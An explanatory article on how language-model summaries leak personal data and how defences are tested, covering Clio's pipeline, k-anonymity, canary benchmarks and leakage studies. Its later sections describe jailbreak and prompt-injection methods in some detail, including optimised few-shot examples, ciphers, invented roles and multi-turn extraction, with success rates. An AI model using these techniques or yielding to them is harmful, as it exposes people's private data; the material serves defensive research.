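# Attacks on privacy-preserving summarisation by language models, and how real-time defences are tested

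## What is a privacy-preserving summary, and what counts as breaking one?

A privacy-preserving summary is a short account of one or more texts that keeps the substance and leaves out whatever would identify the people in them. Statistical agencies have worked on the same problem in tables of figures for decades. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the problem now extends to ordinary prose. A hospital can ask a model to summarise a complaint without naming the patient, and an AI company can ask one what its customers discuss in millions of chats. Often the protection is an instruction to the model to omit personal details, sometimes with filters or a second model as a check. How well it works depends a good deal on who is seeking the details and what text they can get the model to read.

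### Three uses and their attackers

The simplest use involves one sensitive document. Suppose a housing office's call-centre staff can ask a model to summarise a tenant's letter but can't open the letter themselves. The likely attacker is a member of staff, or anyone else who can reach the same chat window. They see the summary and the answers to any follow-up questions, and can insert only their own requests. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes these attempts as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user and needs only to be able to send queries. One kind is a jailbreak, a request worded to make a model break its own rules. For example, an employee might ask for the letter to be retold as a short story, with the characters under their real names. Someone who receives only the finished summary can't insert anything, but can still compare it with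 what they know about the tenants.

A second use is the aggregate summary, which describes a group of conversations without showing the conversations themselves. The best-documented example is Clio, a system the AI company Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compare it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing anyone's searches. In 2024 the main readers were Anthropic's own analysts. Anthropic (2026) has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the non-profit METR design studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each, and put the aggregate results online, so any member of the public can now be the attacker. Outsiders see only descriptions of groups and the share of conversations in each, but anyone with a Claude account can also write chats that may end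 up in the sample.

Researchers disagree about how much that last ability matters. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, planted chats in a local copy of Clio to expose one person's illness. They assume an attacker who knows which models the system uses, the smallest group it will publish, and a few facts about the target. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also treats no part of the method as secret. Its attacker is the "motivated intruder" of British data-protection guidance, a competent person who will use any public resource, here with help from the best AI models. Anthropic still considers planting impractical, because it publishes a sample's dates only after the study and the planted chats would have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers,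 and people who know them, may learn a study's design beforehand.

The third use is an assistant that summarises a web page or an email while it has access to the user's private data, such as the rest of the inbox. The user is the victim, and the attacker is whoever wrote the page or email. The attacker needs no account and may never see the summary, but can fill the page with text, including instructions to the assistant. Placing instructions in material a model processes, so that it follows them as if they were legitimate, is called prompt injection. For example, an email might contain an order in white text to forward the user's other messages. For the attack to succeed, the private data must also reach the attacker, for instance in a reply or a web request.

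NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says current models enforce no security boundary between the two. The weakness extends beyond email assistants to Clio, whose models also process text written by strangers, so a planted conversation can contain instructions.

### Identifiers, redaction and re-identification

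In an invented chat, Marta Lind tells an assistant that she is 61, that she pilots the ferry out of Skerrow, a small harbour town, and that her doctor has just diagnosed an underactive thyroid. Her fingers keep going numb, and she asks whether the thyroid could be the cause and whether she has to tell her employer.

The US government defines personally identifiable information (PII) as anything that can be used to distinguish one person from others or trace their identity, either alone or combined with other information linked to them. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023) bases its guidance for federal agencies on that definition. Marta's name is a direct identifier because it points to one person. Her age, town and job are indirect identifiers, or quasi-identifiers, which can help identify her when combined, since very few 61-year-olds pilot that ferry.

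Combinations of this sort often identify people. In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, date of birth and five-digit zip code single out 87% of Americans. They also recount how a researcher used those three facts to match names in the Massachusetts voter roll to diagnoses in supposedly anonymous medical data, and so identified the records of the state's governor.

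Redaction means masking or removing the personal details in a text and leaving the rest. Removing "Marta Lind" and "Skerrow" still leaves a 61-year-old ferry pilot with a thyroid condition. A reader who finds the only pilot of that age on a ferry company's staff page has re-identified her, which means linking supposedly anonymous text to a particular person. Garfinkel and colleagues warn that redaction alone is generally not enough for a formal privacy guarantee, and that all information is potentially identifying. If they are right, no fixed list of details to delete is enough, because the risk depends on what else a reader can look up.

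Re-identification means working out who a text is about. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows some public facts about a particular person and uses a system's output to work out a hidden one. For example, a colleague who knows Marta's age and job and has noticed her rubbing her fingers might learn her diagnosis from a published summary. This counts as attribute inference even if the summary never names her.

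### Where a summary becomes a breach

Official statisticians traditionally recognise three kinds of disclosure. Identity disclosure picks a person out of the released data, attribute disclosure reveals something sensitive about them, and inferential disclosure lets a reader estimate something about them more accurately than before. The last kind is awkward because good research also improves guesses about individuals. If a study finds that numb fingers often accompany thyroid trouble, Marta's colleague can guess her diagnosis even if Marta has never used a chatbot.

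Garfinkel and colleagues set out a test that deals with this. Confidentiality fails when an inference about someone improves because the output made use of *that person's* data. What a reader could have inferred from the population at large does not count. (Differential privacy turns the same idea into a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the output.)

For group summaries, Anthropic lists four harms. The first is linking a named person to their use of Claude or to something they discussed with it, such as a bankruptcy. The second is learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person that the data doesn't state. The other two concern groups, for example exposing the members of one recognisable local congregation or a recognisable company's unannounced product plans. An attack can do harm without narrowing the possibilities to one person. Anthropic would worry much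 less if an attacker had twenty identifiable people who might be in a cluster about swimming than if the same twenty might be in a cluster about leaving a partner.

Anthropic does not count general facts about its users as privacy breaches. For example, the fact that some Claude users are hunting for jobs applies to millions of people and exposes none of them. Anthropic also does not treat recovering a suppressed number as a harm in itself. If a table for a cluster of 100 conversations shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, the one missing conversation must have been high, but this harms nobody until someone can attach a name to it. This position is defensible, but it depends heavily on nobody having the information needed to identify the person.

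### Hidden in a crowd: k-anonymity

The classic way to make indirect identifiers less revealing is to ensure that several people share them. A table satisfies k-anonymity if every record matches at least k − 1 others on every set of attributes that could be linked to outside data. Publishers usually achieve this by making values less precise, for instance by replacing an exact age with a ten-year band.

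Machanavajjhala and colleagues show how this can fail, using an invented hospital table of twelve patients. The hospital has truncated the zip codes, grouped the ages into bands and removed the nationalities, so that each patient looks the same as three others in those fields, and k is 4. Alice saw an ambulance take her neighbour Bob away. She knows his zip code and that he is 31, which narrows his record down to four. All four patients have cancer, so Alice learns that Bob has cancer without knowing which record is his.

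In a homogeneity attack, an attacker learns a person's sensitive value because everyone in that person's group shares it. A short calculation suggests that such groups would arise by chance in a large dataset. Suppose 60,000 records are divided into groups of five, and the sensitive attribute has three equally likely values. The chance that all five people in a group share one value is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would therefore be uniform, exposing the sensitive values of about 740 people.

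Variety within the group gives only limited protection. Alice's pen-friend Umeko is in a group where two patients have heart disease and two have a viral infection. Alice knows that Umeko is Japanese and that heart disease is rare among Japanese people, so she concludes that Umeko has the infection. The paper's remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires each group to contain a good spread of sensitive values.

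Group summaries of chats also hide each person in a crowd, but they cannot easily adopt the remedy for groups whose members are too alike. The minimum cluster size, which is the smallest group whose summary a system may publish, resembles k. But a cluster summary is meant to state what its members have in common, so it deliberately reports the kind of uniformity that exposed Bob. Marta is protected because readers cannot tell that she is in the cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees such as k-anonymity and differential privacy are hard to apply to rich text. For k-anonymity, the difficulty is that a chat has no columns, so nobody can list in advance which of its details are the indirect identifiers.

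### One chat through Clio

Clio relies instead on several imperfect barriers in a row. It begins with a random sample of conversations; suppose Marta's is among them. A small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) answers a set question about the chat, such as what the user is asking for, and this answer is called a facet. Anthropic's prompt limits it to two sentences and forbids proper nouns and PII, giving names, locations, phone numbers and email addresses as examples. A good facet for Marta would record that the user asked whether an underactive thyroid can cause numb fingers and whether to tell an employer. The aim is to remove direct identifiers at this stage, because the later stages work from facets and not from the chat. The protection is weaker for ages and occupations, which are not proper nouns and are not mentioned in the prompt, so the model has to judge whether "a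 61-year-old ferry pilot" is too identifying.

Another model converts each facet into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in which similar meanings get similar values. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the embeddings into clusters. (The k is the number of clusters and is unrelated to k-anonymity.) Marta's facet is grouped with other questions about thyroid symptoms. From this point Clio describes only groups, which should keep any one person's story from appearing on its own.

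Clio then discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Without the account minimum, one user with many conversations could fill a cluster alone. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company's plain-language announcement, explains that rare topics might be specific to individuals. Annamalai and colleagues use 50 chats as an example of a threshold, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies. However, k-means assigns every facet to a cluster, so an unusual question can still pass the minimums by ending up in a large cluster of loosely related ones.

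A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the two-sentence summary and the name of at most ten words that people will read for each cluster. It works from 50 randomly chosen facets in the cluster and 50 from just outside it, so that it can describe what sets the group apart. Anthropic also tells this model to leave out private information and to choose a name that reflects most of the members, not just one or two. This should keep out a detail that applies to only one person, such as being a ferry pilot. But Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse, so the same prompt asks for specificity, which can conflict with leaving out private details. Marta's cluster might be named "Explain symptoms and treatment of thyroid disorders". Clio then arranges the clusters into a browsable hierarchy.

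Last comes the privacy auditor, a model that rates whether each cluster's name and summary are safe to release.

| Rating | What the text contains | Released? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Details that identify an individual or a handful of people | No |
| 2 | Details that could identify a specific company, school or community | No |
| 3 | Specifics that might narrow the field to a few thousand people | Yes |
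| 4 | General information that could narrow it further in the right context | Yes |
| 5 | General information only | Yes |

The auditor is meant to catch whatever the earlier stages let through. In its prompt's worked examples, a request for help with a job application to a restaurant in a named small town gets a 2. A discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5 because it points to nobody, however sensitive the subject. Marta's cluster would presumably get a 5 as well, although Alice had the right context to narrow it down. The scale measures what is in the text and can't account for what a particular reader already knows. Summaries rated 4 are released even though, by the scale's own definition, the right context could narrow down who they describe.

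Tamkin and colleagues expect these layers to work in combination, and don't present any one of them as sufficient. Their main concern is that failures could be correlated, with the same detail slipping past several stages. This is a reasonable worry, since Claude models do the extracting, summarising and auditing. When Anthropic uses Clio to find people who break its rules, it skips the size thresholds and the auditor, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts.

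### What "real-time" means

A defence works in real time if it acts on a request or an output before anyone receives the result. It can refuse a suspicious request before it reaches the model, scan a web page for planted instructions before the model processes it, or mask a phone number in the finished summary. Clio's auditor qualifies because it removes a bad summary before an analyst sees it, even though no user is waiting. An email assistant is more constrained because its user is waiting, so every check adds a delay they notice, and every false alarm withholds something they wanted to read.

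Human review can also come before release. Anthropic's staff checked every cluster description before passing it to the outside researchers, which is workable for a research project but too slow for someone who wants an email summarised now. Review can instead happen afterwards, as when Clio turns up a suspicious pattern and Anthropic's enforcement team investigates and may ban the accounts behind it. This can stop the next attempt, but it cannot undo a disclosure that has already happened, such as someone reading another person's diagnosis.

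## How much do summaries leak when nobody is attacking?

A model can leak a patient's name without any attacker, by following its instructions badly. The rate of such leaks is the baseline for judging attacks. If a system already leaks a name in one summary out of ten, an attack that succeeds one time in nine has raised that rate very little.

### Putting names back into anonymous records

To count leaks, researchers need documents full of personal details, which hospitals and courts rarely release. Hughes, Aletras and Ma (2025), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, instead added fictional details to anonymous documents. (An abstractive summary rephrases its source instead of copying sentences from it.) They used two existing collections of documents with summaries, one of hospital records and one of refugee cases. For each document, they invented a person's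 name, age, race, date of birth and address, then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write these into the text. For example, a "Mr. ___" of unstated age became a 50-year-old Mr. Sanchez.

The team tested six models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat were leading systems at the time. The other four, two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Alibaba's Qwen, were open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. The simplest prompt asked for a summary and didn't mention privacy. A stricter one listed what to leave out, including all ages, dates, places and names and any sign of gender, even pronouns. Some prompts added sample summaries, and some had the model anonymise the text in a separate step, either before or after summarising it. Another had the model first answer questions about which personal details the document contained, then write the summary with those answers available.

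The paper first appeared in December 2024 and tested six models of that year's generation, so its scores are out of date. The patterns, such as which kinds of detail leak, are more likely than the scores to carry over to newer models.

Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect leaks and counted them in several ways. The private token ratio is the share of a document's personal details, measured in words or parts of words, that reappear in its summary. The leaked documents ratio is the share of summaries that contain at least one such detail. If a clinic summarises 100 letters, each with 50 words of personal detail, and 60 of the summaries repeat one of those words, the private token ratio is 60 out of 5,000, or 1.2%, while the leaked documents ratio is 60%. The leaked documents ratio matters more to a clinic that wants to put the summaries online, because a single surname can be enough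 to identify a patient.

### Instructions, second passes and extra training

Many leaks remained despite written instructions. DeepSeek-Chat, when given both the list of forbidden details and some sample summaries, had a leaked documents ratio 66 percentage points higher than a Qwen model with extra training, so at least about two in three of DeepSeek-Chat's summaries contained something personal. The sample summaries improved the writing but increased leakage in most of the models.

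Asking the model about the personal details first also tended to backfire. With the smallest Llama, this method scored over 15 points worse on both ratios than summarising first and anonymising afterwards, probably because the answers repeat the details the summary is supposed to omit. In one legal summary, DeepSeek-Chat added a list of what it had removed, including a first name and an age of 94.

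Summarising first and then anonymising the result worked best overall. It cut DeepSeek-Chat's private token ratio to 2% on both collections, and the larger Llama's to 0.6% on the legal cases. This is probably because a summary is much shorter than a hospital record, so the second pass has less text to search. The result is encouraging for real-time defences, many of which check the finished summary. But as the clinic example shows, even 2% of the details can be spread across a large share of the documents.

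Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task, brought the biggest improvement. Hughes and colleagues trained separate medical and legal versions of the four open-weight models. Each training example paired a document about an invented person with the collection's original, anonymous summary. The leaked documents ratio fell for all the models, most sharply on the hospital records, and the summaries became closer to the reference versions. Another measure, the true positive rate, is based on whole details that appear in both source and summary. After fine-tuning, the larger Llama's rate was 0.01% on medical records and zero on legal ones, but the two smallest models still leaked on this measure.

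Some of the gain may be specific to these collections. The training summaries had blanks where the publishers had cut personal details, so the models could learn to leave blanks in the same places. The test documents came from the same collections. A hospital whose notes look different would probably see a smaller improvement.

### Human readers and human writers

Two human annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, read the summaries that the fine-tuned Llama and DeepSeek-Chat wrote for a sample of 100 documents. They found personal details from the source in five of Llama's summaries and in none of DeepSeek-Chat's. At a leak rate of 0.01%, each document would have to contain about 500 personal details to produce five leaks, so the automatic detector was probably missing leaks that people could see. Hughes and colleagues say it failed to flag pronouns, for instance.

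DeepSeek-Chat's result of zero is also far below two in three. A better prompt probably explains part of the difference, and the definition of a leak explains some of the rest. One DeepSeek-Chat summary gave the illnesses of a patient's parents. An annotator considered this a leak because it could make the family easier to re-identify, but the participants disagreed on whether family details counted.

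The annotators also found that, for 13 of the 100 documents, at least one summary contained personal details that were not in the source. One summary by the fine-tuned Llama opened with what looked like a hospital record header, with a name and date of birth. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the model made up the header or had seen it in its original training data. Invented details don't breach the real patient's privacy, but they could match some other person.

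For a human comparison, two doctors wrote privacy-preserving summaries of 74 of the hospital records, half each. The table gives the true positive rate for each kind of detail, and nobody leaked race.

| Who wrote the summary | Gender | Location | Name | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 12.4% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 16.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
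| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The paper's discussion contradicts its location and name columns in places, so those figures need some caution. For example, the discussion gives Llama's location leakage as 12% and lists GPT-4o among the models that leak names. The gender figures are more reliable. Even the doctors leaked gender, by writing "he" or "she".

Hughes and colleagues call the gap between models and doctors substantial, which is fair for gender, but the models of 2024 were already close to the doctors on names and dates. A pronoun reveals much less than a name, since it only halves the number of people a summary could describe. It matters more when a date of birth and a zip code have also leaked, as the case of the Massachusetts governor showed.

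### Planting strings that can't be mistaken

Much of the uncertainty in these results comes from deciding what counts as a personal detail. Testers can avoid this problem by planting a canary in the data before running the system. A canary is a unique made-up string, such as an email address that belongs to nobody. If it appears in the output, it can only have come from the planted text, and an ordinary text search will find it.

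*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) applied this to summaries of groups of conversations, the kind that Clio produces. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted canaries at a rate of 60%. The canaries included email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and short unusual phrases. A program sorted the conversations into 54 clusters by the words they contained, then described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Fifty-two of the clusters contained canaries.

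Mehta defines two leak rates. The per-canary leak rate treats every appearance of a canary in a conversation as one instance:

per-canary leak rate = instances whose canary appears in their cluster's summary ÷ all canary instances in published clusters = 51 ÷ 1,835 = 2.8%

The cluster-level leak rate counts summaries:

cluster-level leak rate = clusters whose summary contains at least one canary ÷ published clusters with a canary in their conversations = 50 ÷ 52 = 96.2%

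Both numbers describe the same 51 leaks. The average cluster held about 35 canary instances (1,835 ÷ 52), but a summary only has room to quote a few conversations. Almost every summary exposed one canary and left out the other 34 or so, so only about 2.8% of the canary instances leaked, even though nearly all the summaries were unsafe to publish.

The per-canary rate is more useful to somebody wondering about their own chat, which had roughly a 1 in 36 chance of exposure. But it can be misleading as a measure of the system, because a company could lower it just by collecting more chats. If ten times as many conversations fell into the same 52 clusters, and each leaking summary still quoted one canary, the per-canary rate would drop to 0.28% while the cluster-level rate stayed at 96%. The cluster-level rate is the better guide for a publisher deciding whether a set of summaries is fit to release.

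The 96% isn't an estimate for real systems either. To show what happens when user text goes straight into a report, Mehta chose a summariser that quotes conversations, and no language model wrote any of the summaries. Canaries were also planted at a rate of 60%, so any conversation it quoted was more likely than not to contain one. Real traffic presumably contains far fewer identifiers. Clio's models rewrite conversations instead of quoting them, although personal details can survive its first stage.

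### A defence that scores zero

Mehta then ran the same summariser with two protections, a minimum cluster size of 25 conversations and a redaction filter. The filter searched each summary for patterns typical of personal details, such as the @ sign and domain of an email address, and replaced any match with a placeholder. None of the remaining 1,699 canary instances appeared in a summary, so both leak rates fell to zero.

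The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32, a drop of 41%. The loss looks smaller when measured in conversations, since the 22 missing clusters held only 136 of the 1,835 canary instances, about 7%. These clusters must have been small, but an analyst looking for rare forms of misuse might well want the small clusters most. Mehta also reports that the remaining clusters were about as coherent as before, scoring 0.662 compared with 0.653 previously. This score only measures how similar the conversations in a cluster are, not whether a reader would learn as much from the redacted summaries.

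Mehta didn't test the two protections separately, but the published figures allow a rough separation. All 32 surviving clusters contained canaries. In the unprotected run, only two of the clusters with canaries had clean summaries. If the clusters and quotations were the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 32 survivors would have leaked under the size minimum alone, a cluster-level rate of about 94%. The filter therefore did nearly all the work. A large crowd offers little protection when the summary quotes one member's phone number. (Unlike Clio, the benchmark also sets no minimum number of accounts.)

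The test was unusually easy for the filter. The planted emails and phone numbers followed fixed formats, and Mehta describes the filter's patterns as covering emails, phone numbers, ZIP codes and "canary-like strings". A filter written to match the format of the test strings will almost certainly find them, but in real data nobody marks the sensitive phrases beforehand. The code in the paper's appendix has only the first three patterns. If the experiment used that code, the result would be less circular but harder to explain, because nothing in the code would catch a short unusual phrase. A result of zero would then mean that the protected summaries happened not to quote any.

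Exact matching can also miss a leak. Suppose a canary is a full street address and the filter masks only its ZIP code. The text no longer matches the canary, so the test records no leak, even though the summary still contains the street and house number.

Paraphrase is a bigger gap, because a summary that described Marta Lind by her age, job and illness would give the filter nothing to mask, and the canary test would count no leak. Mehta acknowledges this and treats the measured rate as a lower bound. The benchmark is most useful as a routine check before release, as Mehta suggests, because a canary in a summary proves that something has gone wrong. Finding no canaries is much weaker evidence that a system is safe, especially if its model paraphrases everything it processes.

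### Canaries in live services

Canaries can also reveal leaks that occur before a summary is written. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes how the security company Dragos sent around two million prompts containing canaries to AI services and found breaches at three providers. Each prompt contained unique web links and working login keys for empty cloud accounts, so any use of a key could be traced to one prompt, according to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. In the largest breach, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the keys within hours. None of the three providers knew about the intrusions until Dragos told them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company, which passes customers' requests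 to many AI providers, had dropped three of them and withdrawn "zero data retention" status from 125 endpoints. A triggered canary doesn't always mean theft. The Chinese developer MiniMax said that its own security system had collected links from some prompts and opened some of those links, as anoni.net reported in *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). A stranger trying a key is much stronger evidence of theft than a visit to a link. If someone sends a confidential letter to be summarised, a breach like those Dragos found exposes the whole letter, even if the model leaves the names out of its summary.

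## How do users talk a model into revealing what it was told to withhold?

A user trying to get the withheld details can word a request in any way and can usually try again if it fails. In the housing office, the model needs the tenant's whole letter in its prompt to write the summary. The name and phone number are therefore available to the model for every reply, and often only its training and one instruction keep them out.

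Attackers can invent a role or purpose that seems to justify revealing the withheld information, or show the model examples of an assistant that always answers. They can also change the language or format, spread the request over several messages, or ask narrow questions whose answers together reveal the information.

### A test with private data in the prompt

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *PIG*, compared several of these approaches on the same data. For each test, they put a short list of fictitious people's details in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The user then asked for one person's entry. The 560 requests came from TrustLLM, a public set of tests, and covered addresses, phone numbers, phone passwords, bank accounts, driver's licences, US social security numbers and SSH keys (which give access to servers). They counted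 an attack as successful if the exact value appeared anywhere in the reply.

Half the tests used a prompt that mentioned only that the question came from a third party, and the rest used a strict version that also forbade disclosure under any circumstances. The team tested four small open-weight models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna) as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They compared their own method, PIG, with a plain request and ten published jailbreaks. The table gives success rates for some of these methods against the two commercial models.

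| Approach | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, strict | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.5, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Story within a story | 14.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request reworded inside another task | 45.7% | 5.7% | 45.7% | 0% |
| Five ordinary examples | 5.7% | 0% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Five optimised examples (PIG) | 97.1% | 77.1% | 85.7% | 31.4% |
| Translation into less common languages | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
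| Cipher | 74.3% | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0% |
| Encrypted request with decoding code | 97.1% | 60.0% | 82.9% | 11.4% |
| 29 known techniques combined | 100% | 37.1% | 40.0% | 0% |

The strict columns are closer to privacy-preserving summarisation because they are the only ones where the model had an explicit order to withhold the data. That order stopped every plain request, so a developer who tested only plain requests would think it worked.

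All the scores for these two models are multiples of 1/35, so each is probably based on only 35 requests. PIG's 31.4% would then be 11 successes, which is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 48%.

### Invented roles and purposes

A user can make a disclosure look legitimate by inventing a role or purpose. A housing office employee might claim to be the tenant's case worker, or ask for the letter as a short story, as in the earlier example. They might also invent an ordinary task, such as correcting a draft that needs the missing phone number.

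In Wang and colleagues' test, rewording the request as part of another task worked in almost half of attempts against both commercial models. The strict instruction nearly eliminated these successes. Using a story worked less often, partly because a model can continue the story with a made-up phone number.

### Examples that set a pattern

Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts. An attacker can exploit this by writing several made-up exchanges in which an assistant reveals personal details, then adding the real request at the end.

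Ordinary examples of this kind worked on 99.3% of requests to Llama 3 without the strict instruction, but on very few requests to GPT-4o. Using as many as 50 examples did not significantly improve the results. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) similarly found that a fixed set of generic examples largely failed against models trained to keep a secret, while examples tailored to one secret did better in early trials.

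PIG tailors its examples in two stages. It begins by copying the wording of the real request, but with invented people and values, so that every example concerns the same kind of detail. Then it alters the examples to make disclosure more likely. The attacker chooses an opening that a cooperative answer would have, and a program calculates

loss = −log P(cooperative opening | examples + request)

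A lower loss means the model is more likely to begin its reply that way. The program shortlists 256 replacements for each position using gradients, which estimate how changing each word or part of a word would affect the loss. It tries 512 altered versions, keeps the one with the lowest loss and sends it to the model. It repeats this up to 500 times, stopping early if a reply contains something that looks like the private detail. The final examples can read oddly because nothing in the method keeps them readable, and this may help a detector spot them.

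The difference was largest for Llama 2. Prompts with five ordinary examples succeeded on 7.1% of requests, and on none under the strict instruction. PIG's optimised examples raised those rates to 100% and 91.4%. Calculating gradients requires access to a model's internals, so the team attacked GPT-4o and Claude with prompts that had succeeded against the open-weight models.

These results concern data in the prompt, so they bear directly on summarisation. Wang and colleagues also tested for memorised training data by asking the four open-weight models for email addresses from the public archive of Enron, a bankrupt American energy company. The prompt didn't contain the answers. With five examples of names and addresses, PIG obtained the right address for 41% to 62.5% of requests, depending on the model. Some of these may be guesses, because the examples also show how companies build addresses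 from names. The Enron results have little bearing on summarisation, where the main risk is leaking the document in the prompt.

All six models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models resist attacks better, at least on other subjects. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) recorded attack success rates of 2.7% for Claude Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for the newer Fable 5.1. It tested requests for harmful material rather than private data, so its figures aren't directly comparable with PIG's.

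A low success rate per attempt also offers limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a request that works 1% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − 0.99ᴷ, or about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. Limiting the number of requests can therefore matter as much as improving the refusal rate.

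### Other languages and formats

Developers do much of their safety training on ordinary text in widely spoken languages, so a model may refuse a request in English but grant the same request in a rarer language or a code. Without the strict instruction, translation obtained the private data on 98.6% of requests to Mistral and 79.6% of requests to Vicuna. It never worked on the other four models.

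Codes showed almost the opposite pattern. Encrypted requests with decoding instructions worked best against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3, and much worse against the other small models. Wang and colleagues attribute the success against the commercial models to those models' stronger reasoning, since a model must decipher a request before it can comply. If they are right, more capable models are more vulnerable to this kind of attack unless their safety training improves too. An encoded reply is also harder for a phone number filter to catch, because the number no longer looks like one.

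### Requests spread over a conversation

A refusal gives an attacker information about what to ask next. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) tested how much this helps. In one scenario, a model acted for a hospital and answered an insurer's questions about a claim. It had the patient's record, with each item labelled as shareable or not. A second model played the attacker and planned each message based on the replies so far, for up to 100 turns.

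An attacker that replanned after every reply obtained the patient's family medical history in 75% of conversations (15 of 20). A single-message attack from earlier research succeeded for only 15% of patients, even with 100 separate tries. An earlier conversational attack reached 55%, so most of the gain probably came from using a conversation instead of a single message. Das and colleagues saw no leaks in ordinary conversations, where nobody was trying to extract the withheld information.

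Attackers most often asked pointed, systematic questions. Broad questions and open requests for the secret were the next most common tactics, and some attackers claimed authority or posed hypothetical cases. Success also depended heavily on the attacker's ability. When the team changed only the size of the model playing a more methodical attacker, the success rate rose from 55% with 8 billion parameters to 90% with 70 billion.

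It isn't clear when in a conversation the risk is greatest. In a test about confidential meetings, the methodical attacker's chance of getting a leak peaked after 10 to 20 turns. *Loose Lips* (2026), which studied conversations between pairs of AI agents, instead found that leakage per turn peaked in the first one or two turns for almost every model. Even so, six-turn conversations leaked up to three times as much unique information as the first turn usually did, so a test that stops after one message will miss much of the leakage.

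### Small answers that add up

Some questions seem too minor to refuse. A housing officer might ask whether the tenant is over 60, whether they live alone, and whether they work shifts. If each yes-or-no answer rules out half the remaining people, twenty answers are enough to single out one person among about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), even if no reply contains a name. The information in real answers overlaps, so an attacker would need more of them.

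Small answers also make attribute inference possible. In one of Das and colleagues' conversations, the model revealed that a patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the attacker correctly inferred depression. In attacks that allowed such inferences, the attacker identified patients' mental health conditions in 70% of cases, but also guessed a condition for every patient who had none.

Checking each reply separately is a weak defence against an attacker who combines replies to work out a secret. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests this kind of attack with a secret that no single source holds, so the attacker must combine answers from several sources to infer it.

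### When summarising helps the attacker

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. A graph-based version first turns the documents into a database of entities, such as people and illnesses, and the relationships between them, each with a written description.

In *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025) attacked such systems through ordinary user requests. They built databases from 5,000 Enron emails and 5,000 online conversations between doctors and patients, then sent 250 requests per attack. An untargeted attack used an unrelated phrase to retrieve more or less random facts. A targeted attack used wording likely to retrieve a particular kind of detail, such as a phone number. In both attacks, the researchers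 then asked the model to list what it had retrieved.

Organising facts into a graph can make them easier to extract. With one model, the targeted attack obtained 727 personal details from the Enron emails through a graph-based system, compared with 48 through ordinary retrieval. On the medical conversations, the counts were similar (201 and 207). The targeted attack had extracted around 5% of all the entities in the medical database after 50 requests, and over 27% after 250.

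Liu and colleagues then tried summarising the retrieved material before the answering model received it. One version copied out the relevant sentences and another rewrote them. Both reduced leakage under untargeted attacks, and rewriting worked better, because a summary leaves out facts unrelated to the question. Under targeted attacks, neither version reduced leakage of the details the attacker wanted, and sometimes more of the related entities and relationships leaked. The summariser keeps what the question asks for, so if someone asks for a tenant's phone number, a good summary will include it.

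This is strong evidence against treating summarisation as a protection in itself, but weaker evidence against privacy-preserving summaries, because the two summarising prompts told the model to select or rewrite whatever was relevant to the question and didn't mention privacy. A system could instead write one redacted summary before any question arrives and answer only from that summary. Liu and colleagues didn't test this design. It would be less useful, because nobody can anticipate every legitimate question.

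### Refusals, leaks and inventions

Researchers often measure jailbreaks by counting refusals, which are easy to recognise. For private data, this count can either miss leaks or overstate them. Under the strict instruction, Llama 2 refused 94.3% of PIG's requests and leaked the right value in 91.4%, so at least 85.7% of its replies did both. In one of them, the model gave the SSH key, then apologised and explained at length why it couldn't share it. Vicuna, by contrast, never refused the story attack but gave the right value only about one time in ten.

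Even a model that does refuse may leak the secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) examines cases in which a model states nothing private, but the secret in its prompt subtly affects its harmless replies, and an attacker can infer the secret from statistical patterns in those replies.

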